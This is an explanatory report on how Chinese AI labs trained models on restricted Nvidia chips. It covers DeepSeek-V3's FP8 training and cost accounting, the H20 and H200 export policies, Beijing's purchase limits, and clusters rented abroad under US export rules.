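Overlapping communication with calculation takes up some of the GPU's computing capacity, because its own processors have to move the data. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that carry out its calculations, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15 per cent, for communication. These units send tokens over InfiniBand, forward arriving tokens over NVLink and add up the results that come back from the experts. Their Tensor Cores are almost idle during this work. DeepSeek found that 20 units were enough to use the full speed of both kinds of link. Its engineers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level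 instruction language, so that the transfers would interfere less with calculations on the rest of the chip.

An H100 cluster would face most of the same problems. DualPipe mainly hides traffic between servers, and H100 servers connect to each other no faster than H800 servers do. The H100 also has no separate processor for moving data, which is why the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* recommends that chip makers in general build one. The cut in NVLink speed probably mattered indirectly. It ruled out tensor parallelism, so DeepSeek relied more on splitting the model between servers, which created more traffic to hide.

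### Training in FP8

DeepSeek was the first lab to publish a very large model trained with FP8 arithmetic, although Nvidia's software had supported FP8 for some time. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, which limits both precision and range. The format DeepSeek chose uses one bit for the sign, four for the number's rough size and three for its digits. Rounding can change a number by up to 6 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent in BF16, a 16-bit format. The largest number DeepSeek's format can hold is 448.

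Most of the arithmetic in training comes from three multiplications for each grid of weights: one in the forward pass, one to trace the error back to the layer's inputs, and one to work out the adjustments to the weights. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8, which in theory doubles their speed. It kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for the operations that are most sensitive to rounding or cost little anyway:

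- turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end
- scoring the experts for each token
- attention
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range

The program also keeps a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, because each adjustment is tiny compared with the parameter it changes, and most adjustments would disappear in rounding in FP8. The program adds up the adjustments in 32 bits too. DeepSeek found that BF16 was accurate enough for the running averages that guide the adjustments. Storing these averages in BF16 instead of 32 bits saves four bytes per parameter, or about 2.7 terabytes for the whole model.

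**Scaling in small blocks.** To fit numbers into FP8, engineers normally divide a whole grid of them by one scaling factor, chosen so that the largest value just fits. A single extreme value can then make the others too small for FP8 to represent. Suppose the largest value in a grid is 4,480 and a typical one is 0.005. Dividing by ten brings the largest down to 448, but the typical value becomes 0.0005, which FP8 rounds to zero.

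DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group. For the values that pass between layers, a group is 128 of the 7,168 numbers that represent one token, so each token has 56 factors. For weights, a group is a 128-by-128 block.

DeepSeek also tried grouping the error signals in the backward pass into 128-by-128 blocks, because these would have been simpler to handle, but a test model with 16 billion parameters became unstable and failed to train. DeepSeek's explanation is that these signals vary greatly from one token to the next, so a block that covers 128 tokens often mixes very large values with very small ones.

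Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products. In FP8, the H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits while adding these products, and the errors accumulate. When DeepSeek tested this on random matrices, with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 per cent. Its program therefore moves the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products. These units add it to a 32-bit total and apply the scaling factors at the same time. While one set of threads does this, another keeps the Tensor Cores busy.

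To test its full FP8 training recipe, DeepSeek trained two smaller MoE models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on 0.9 trillion. For both models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by less than 0.25 per cent between FP8 and BF16. DeepSeek regards this as within the normal random variation between runs.

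That is good evidence for models of that size, but weaker evidence for V3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as the larger test model and was trained on 16 times as many tokens. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3 for comparison. Doing so would have cost at least as much as the V3 run itself. V3's training was stable, though, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved copy.

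The H800 has the same FP8 circuits as the H100, including the imprecise addition, so DeepSeek was working around a weakness of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, directly supports scaling in small blocks, but Nvidia cannot sell those chips to China without a licence. FP8 does help with slow links by reducing traffic. DeepSeek sent tokens to their experts in FP8 and returned the results in BF16, so each number took three bytes for the round trip instead of four.

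### How fast the chips ran

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb used earlier, and DeepSeek reports that it took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing one by the other gives the speed that each chip achieved:

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second

That is 35 per cent of the H800's BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Zhao and colleagues report two higher figures for the same run because they count the arithmetic of comparing tokens, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Each token is compared only with earlier ones, so half of the possible comparisons are unnecessary. Some engineers count them anyway, and the higher of the two figures includes them.

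| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Speed per chip (TFLOPS) | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only (6 × 37 billion) | 222 billion | 343 | 35% |
| Parameters and the necessary comparisons | 250 billion | 385 | 39% |
| Parameters and all comparisons | about 280 billion | 432 | 44% |

The three speeds are for the same run and agree, which makes the reported GPU-hours plausible. If DeepSeek had used five times as many GPU-hours, its chips would have run at about 7 per cent of their peak, which would be very poor for engineers this careful. Anyone can confirm the number of active parameters from the published weights. The number of tokens is harder to check, so readers have to rely on DeepSeek's figure.

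All these percentages somewhat overstate the run's efficiency, because they use the BF16 peak although most of the multiplications were in FP8. The run's 385 trillion operations per second is only 19 per cent of the FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion. Attention ran at higher precision, so a fair figure lies between 19 per cent and the BF16-based percentages. Part of the loss comes from the bubbles and the 20 reserved processors, and part from the extra work of scaling and adding FP8 numbers.

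V3 still achieved much higher utilisation than the MoE model on Fire-Flyer 2, which reached about 24 per cent by the same rule of thumb. FP8 and the faster links must both have contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because DeepSeek gives FP8's doubling of speed only as a theoretical figure.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's best-known number, its $5.576 million estimate of V3's training cost, is 2,788,000 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2,664,000 of those GPU-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

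DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so the figure is an estimate of what renting the chips for the final run would have cost. It excludes the price of buying the chips, which would be far higher, as well as salaries and the cost of collecting the training text.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs. Some of these were large. If the larger model in the FP8 comparison had 21 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V2, and the smaller one had 2.4 billion, like DeepSeek's other models of that size, then training each model twice to compare number formats took about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8 per cent of the compute used to pre-train V3.

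The 5,000 GPU hours of post-training are also low because they cover only V3's own training. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly with examples written by an early model from its R1 series, and the total excludes the GPU time used to produce that model.

The Decoder reports outside estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. These don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's figure, which covers only the rent for the final training run, because a company spends much more than that on a model. A fair comparison with an American model uses the cost of the final run for both, or the cost of the whole programme for both.

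### Other disclosed runs on H800s

Three more Chinese papers describe training on H800s. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which appeared in Nature, gives the cost of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes another reasoning model, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters. Nvidia lost the right to sell the H800 freely in China more than a year and a half before MiniMax and Moonshot published, so both labs had either kept their chips for some time or rented them from someone who had.

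| Model | Part of training | H800s | GPU-hours | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All stages of the final run | 2,048 | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and examples, starting from V3 | 512 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning only | 512 | about 260,000 | $534,700 |
| Kimi K2 | Pre-training | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

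R1's total has three parts. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, in about 198 hours on 512 chips. R1 itself took another 80 hours, and preparing examples for it took 5,000 GPU-hours. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a question, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

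Reinforcement learning often requires a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will score. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. This saves a great deal of memory and computation on any chip.

Generating the answers is inference, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. V3 has a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead, which the main model then only has to check. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of these predictions are correct and that using them makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek also used the module when training R1. The H800 suits this work because its memory is as fast as the H100's.

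The $294,000 is on top of V3's cost. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that public discussion often confused R1's reinforcement learning with V3's pre-training, which took 18 times as many GPU-hours.

MiniMax's figure needs the same care. M1 has 456 billion total and 45.9 billion active parameters, and its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s. Before that, however, MiniMax had trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens:

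6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost two-thirds of V3's pre-training. At the speed of V3's chips and $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost more than $3 million, about six times the published amount. The earlier model also had its own pre-training.

MiniMax saved arithmetic in a different place from DeepSeek. In ordinary attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and reasoning models write very long answers. Seven of every eight layers in M1 instead use "lightning attention", for which the arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length. *MiniMax-M1* estimates that M1 needs about a quarter of the arithmetic R1 does for an answer of 100,000 tokens, a theoretical count that would be the same on any chip. The new design also caused the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them to round numbers differently,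 and the model's scores did not improve until engineers had dealt with the mismatch.

Kimi K2 is the closest comparison to V3. Moonshot borrowed much of V3's architecture, including MLA, and trained K2, which has 32.6 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training V3, it would have taken about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Each of Moonshot's servers held eight H800s and eight network cards as fast as DeepSeek's, but Moonshot connected the servers with RoCE, an Ethernet-based network that is cheaper than InfiniBand and has longer delays.

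Moonshot nevertheless organised its training differently. It rejected DualPipe because storing two copies of a trillion parameters would take too much memory. Instead, it adapted an older pipeline schedule so that most communication could still overlap with computation. Moonshot also spread each layer's experts over 16 GPUs in two servers, whereas DeepSeek had used eight servers. K2 has half as many attention heads as V3, so there is less attention computation to overlap with communication, and using fewer servers reduces the communication needed. K2 has no four-server limit, since it would have no effect when the experts are on only two servers.

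The labs disagreed about FP8 as well. Moonshot stored some intermediate results in FP8 to save memory, but it did not calculate in FP8 because early tests suggested this might make the model worse. It moved most of the remaining intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory (two terabytes per server) and fetched them back for the backward pass.

Moonshot trained a model of similar cost on the same chip without DualPipe, FP8 arithmetic or a limit on how many servers each token could be sent to, so the H800 cannot have made any of these necessary. Both labs overlapped communication with calculation, and neither used tensor parallelism in training. DeepSeek said it avoided tensor parallelism because NVLink was slow, while Moonshot gave no reason.

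## Chips made to comply: the H20 and the H200

After October 2023 Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 freely in China, and the H20 became the strongest AI chip it could offer there without a licence. The H20 has 41 per cent fewer cores than the H100, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and reads it faster.

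Two years later, the US government also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a full-speed chip. After each approval, the Chinese government held back purchases of the approved chip.

### Why the H20 suits inference better than pre-training

Take a model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each, 60 gigabytes in all. To generate one token, a chip has to read all 60 gigabytes from memory and perform two operations per parameter, or 60 billion. On an H20:

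- reading takes 60 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 15 milliseconds
- arithmetic takes 60 billion ÷ 148 trillion per second = 0.4 milliseconds

The chip reads from memory and does arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the time per token. On an H100, reading takes 17.9 milliseconds and arithmetic only 0.06. The H100's much faster arithmetic therefore doesn't help, and the H20 generates each token 19 per cent faster. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimated before the H20 went on sale that it would be more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference.

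A busy service handles many conversations at once. In each round, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce a token for every conversation, so the arithmetic grows with the number of conversations while the reading time stays the same. The table shows how many milliseconds each round takes, based on the H100 and H200 specifications in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

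| Conversations at once | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 52 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| 256 | 104 | 17.9 | 15.5 |

Computing speed begins to limit the H20 when it handles about 37 conversations at once, compared with 295 for the H100. A busy service with short conversations would therefore do much better on H100s.

Long conversations change the result again, because the chip must also store and read each conversation's keys and values, which conversations cannot share. Suppose the model stores 0.25 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes two gigabytes. With the parameters also in memory, an H20 has room for 18 such conversations, an H100 for 10 and an H200 for 40. Reading the parameters and all the stored keys and values takes about 24 milliseconds on both the H20 and the H100, so the H20 produces about 750 tokens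 per second and the H100 about 420. The H200 produces almost 1,400. Real chips are slower because they never reach their full bandwidth and need some memory for other things.

DeepSeek's models suit the H20 less well. Because all 128 heads in multi-head latent attention work on the same 576 numbers, the chip has to perform about 240 operations for every byte it reads. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H20 can perform only 37 operations, while an H100 can perform 295. An H100's peak speed on this part of the work is more than five times an H20's. The H20 is also slow at reading a user's prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and so performs many operations for each parameter it reads.

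In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then has its parameters adjusted. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth mostly limits the first step, while the second needs fast arithmetic. *RollArt* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which H20s generate the answers and H800s do the training. The H800s often train on answers from a slightly older version of the model while the H20s generate new ones, which reduces the time either group spends waiting for the other. A lab with a limited stock of H800s could therefore add H20s and save the faster chips for training.

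Pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic speed. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same utilisation, it would need about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time. They would cost $164 million at Wccftech's figure of about $12,000 per chip. H20s might achieve higher utilisation because their memory and links are fast relative to their arithmetic speed. But even at 60 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,048 H20s would need about seven months.

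### H20 sales in 2024 and 2025

Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in February 2024. It sold about a million that year, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Reuters quoted in July 2025. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s. These sales added far more to China's capacity to run models than to its capacity to pre-train them.

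Demand for the H20 jumped after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Reuters reported the next month that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders, and in April The Information put orders for the first three months of the year at $16 billion or more. Nvidia's figures are consistent with that total. Nvidia (2025) gave investors the amounts below after the licence requirement of 9 April. The chip counts are rough because they assume a price of $12,000 per chip.

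| H20 sales | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sold from 27 January 2025 until the licence requirement | $4.6 billion | 380,000 |
| Not shipped in the same quarter because of the requirement | $2.5 billion | 210,000 |
| Expected loss of sales in the next quarter | $8.0 billion | 670,000 |

These total $15.1 billion, so Chinese buyers received less than a third of what Nvidia would probably have sold them in six months. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and components that it no longer expected to sell, $1 billion less than it had predicted in April.

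The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant H20 licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July, and about $50 million worth of the chip in the next. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator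 had also told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another compliant chip.

Beijing may have had real security concerns, but it also had a commercial reason to discourage H20 purchases. The H20 is best at inference, the work that Chinese labs can most easily move to Huawei's processors, so every H20 they bought was potentially a lost sale for a Chinese chip maker.

### How the US government opened H200 sales

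On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Unlike the H20, the H200 is fast enough for pre-training as well as inference.

In January 2026 the administration put this into practice with two measures, an export rule and a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that both use the same performance thresholds. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) confirms that the tariff covers the H200. Together they require each shipment to take a detour:

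1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States, where the importer pays a 25 per cent duty.
3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to a Chinese customer that the US government has approved.

Shipping directly from Taiwan would avoid the duty, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for exports to China from outside the United States. The tariff proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses. It also denies importers the refund they can often claim when they re-export goods. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The US Constitution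 forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects its share at import.

The exporter also has to show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the licence application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

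By May 2026 the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters. The Financial Times later reported a limit of 100,000 chips per company. If all ten had the same limit, they could have bought up to a million chips in total.

Nvidia shipped very few H200s to China at first, although American licences were no longer the main obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (Reuters, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

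### How Beijing limited H200 purchases

The White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July 2026 Beijing partly relented. The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

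In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland (summarised by Reuters in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). This was a tenth of what Washington allowed each company. Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to give Chinese chip makers more room to grow. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

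Ten thousand H200s are still a useful training cluster. If each ran as fast as DeepSeek's chips did, they could repeat V3's pre-training in about 11 days, or complete a run ten times as large in less than four months. They are much less useful to a company that also has to serve hundreds of millions of users, which is presumably why officials attached a condition about inference.

### Do these sales weaken Chinese chip makers or strengthen Chinese labs?

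Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called giving it up "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump also cited jobs, manufacturing and revenue for taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

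The strategic part of this argument is that labs able to buy Nvidia chips write their software for those chips, and moving it to another company's processors takes a lot of work. A Chinese chip maker without those customers also has less money to spend on its next design.

Opponents of the sales want to keep computing power away from Chinese labs to protect the American lead in AI. Their case is stronger against the H200 than against the H20. One company's full allowance of 100,000 H200s would have almost 50 times the arithmetic speed of the cluster that trained V3, while the same number of H20s would have about seven times the cluster's speed.

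If Chinese chip makers can already sell everything they produce, Nvidia's sales in China take little business from them and instead give the labs more computing power. Prices suggest this was the case in 2026. By the end of October, mainland sellers were offering servers with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Buyers would probably not have paid that much if they could get enough suitable Chinese processors.

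Over a longer period, Huang's argument is more convincing. A lab has much more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's processors if it might lose its supply of H200s at any time. Huang has said that US restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But Beijing's own restrictions contributed to that loss, so it doesn't measure the effect of the US restrictions alone.

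The Chinese government seems to believe that both effects are real. It let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips have yet to match them, according to Reuters, and tried to reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. It had less reason to compromise on the H20, which is of little use for pre-training and competes with Chinese processors for inference. Beijing's policy has been partly responsible for the labs' shortage of Nvidia chips since mid-2025.

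### The chips in Hong Kong and the end of shipments

Chinese companies also tried to buy weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each, as Reuters reported on 20 October 2026 in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, and it complies with the export rules. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. Neither government blocked the sales, but Nvidia could not make enough cards. It told customers that it could not guarantee delivery, and one person told Reuters that buyers might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later lowered that to about 1 per cent, or some 60,000 cards.

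On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports to the mainland. Small numbers had reached the mainland through intermediaries. The stockpile's combined arithmetic speed is about four times that of all the H20s Nvidia sold in 2024.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but it left them out of its forecast for the next quarter.

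That $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage, because each chip would have sold for only $4,000. A year earlier, an H200 with its share of a server had cost about $38,000 in mainland China. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000 chips, or roughly 10,000 for each of six companies. Given Kessler's testimony, it is unlikely that many chips had arrived before that quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or other sellers may have brought them to Hong Kong. The estimate of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, may also be too high.

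Kress did not say why Nvidia had stopped or whether it would start again. She had replaced Huang the week before, and the US government had issued its rule on remote access to chips only a day earlier. By early December Nvidia had not announced any new shipments. The H200s already in Hong Kong still needed Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

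## Clusters rented abroad and chips obtained without a licence

Chinese labs could also train on Nvidia chips in other countries, or on chips exported to China without a licence. Exporting chips without a required licence was illegal, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to buy, as long as they stayed abroad and belonged to someone else.

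### Why renting was lawful

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or are transferred abroad, but a customer who logs in to a remote server receives only the results of its calculations. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The later chip controls left both opinions in place.

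The 2023 requirement for a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China also covered their foreign subsidiaries. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's B200s, but a Malaysian company could buy them without one and rent all of them to ByteDance.

The ownership rule's status was somewhat unclear for a year, because the diffusion rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations and BIS planned to withdraw the diffusion rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the ownership rule still applied, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains. But data centres that might have received chips without the required licence could keep using them until further notice.

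BIS warned in May 2025 that renting computing power to a Chinese customer might require a licence if the supplier knew the customer would use it to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and INF Tech

The largest cluster with a published chip count is ByteDance's in Malaysia. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, a committee that wants tighter controls, cites press accounts that ByteDance was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s there. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including the surrounding equipment. Aolani's hardware had reportedly been worth about $100 million before the deal.

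In arithmetic speed, this is a very large cluster:

36,000 B200s × 2,250 ÷ 989 ≈ 82,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 40 times the number of chips used to train DeepSeek-V3, and eight times the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received on the mainland by August 2026. If these chips ran at the same share of their peak speed as DeepSeek's did, they could repeat V3's pre-training in about 33 hours, or complete a run a hundred times as large in four and a half months. But the committee describes a deployment in progress and doesn't establish how many chips were working at any date.

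In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had budgeted about $6.8 billion for overseas computing capacity that year, though the company disputed the report.

Much less is public about Alibaba. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba was training its newest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips, and the House Select Committee on the CCP repeats the claim. Neither source gives the number or type of chips. The Financial Times described DeepSeek as an exception because it trained its models inside China.

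INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops models for finance and health care, used a much smaller cluster, but its supply chain is better documented. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025:

1. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by China's Inspur.
2. Aivres sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million.
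3. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech to use.

Each rack was Nvidia's GB200 model, which links 72 Blackwell chips through NVLink, so the cluster had about 2,300 chips. Their combined arithmetic speed equals that of about 5,200 H100s, or of all the A100s and H800s that DeepSeek has disclosed. Export lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement appeared lawful, and INF Tech said it did no military research.

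| Customer | Location | Chips reported | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | 82,000 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks | 5,200 |
| Alibaba | South-East Asia | not reported | unknown |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, started in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, which appeared to serve customers in China.

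Later figures are higher. In December 2025, Bloomberg put Megaspeed's purchases at $4.6 billion or more. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A headline published alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China enabled by Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. These figures may count different things, such as signed contracts, delivered hardware or sales to Chinese customers, so they don't give a reliable number of chips.

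Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies would have been lawful. US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed some of its chips on to China, which would have required a licence. Nvidia would also have needed a licence to supply Megaspeed at all if the company's ultimate parent was in China.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments say they began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and took part in an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US investigating Alice Huang, Singapore’s Megaspeed in Nvidia chip case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records in 2025 and that the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

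Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said six months of inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But on 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it was examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

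There are reasons not to rely on Nvidia's assurance alone. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025. Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November but were still investigating.

### The practical limits of renting

Chinese law requires a company to get a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it exports "important data", or personal information about more than a million people in a year. This requirement is a small obstacle to pre-training abroad on public text, and a larger one to post-training there on Chinese users' conversations. It encourages labs to pre-train abroad and do the work that needs private data at home.

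Text is easy to send to a cluster abroad. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry them in 13 hours. The finished model, at one byte per parameter, would take nine minutes to send back. Images and video take up far more space. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and rented about 300 servers there.

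A lab cannot easily combine its chips in Malaysia with its chips in China for one training run, because the chips would have to exchange data over a long distance at every step. A lab with 10,000 chips in each of two countries therefore has less usable training capacity than one with 20,000 in a single place.

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 36,000 B200s would cost about $950 million a year. In less than three years, the customer would have paid as much as the whole Malaysian build-out cost, without owning any of it. But the customer would not be left with old chips when Nvidia released faster ones.

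High-Flyer could keep using its A100s after 2022 because it owned them and they were already in China. A lab that rents chips abroad lacks that protection and is exposed to changes in foreign law. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. The United States changed its own rules a week later.

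### The rule of November 2026

The new rule contains two separate licence requirements, one based on who uses a data centre and the other on the country the chips are going to.

The first applies to exporters who knowingly supply data centres, "wherever located", that provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed destinations include mainland China and Hong Kong. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts indirect as well as direct access, so a Chinese customer that reaches the data centre through another cloud company is still covered.

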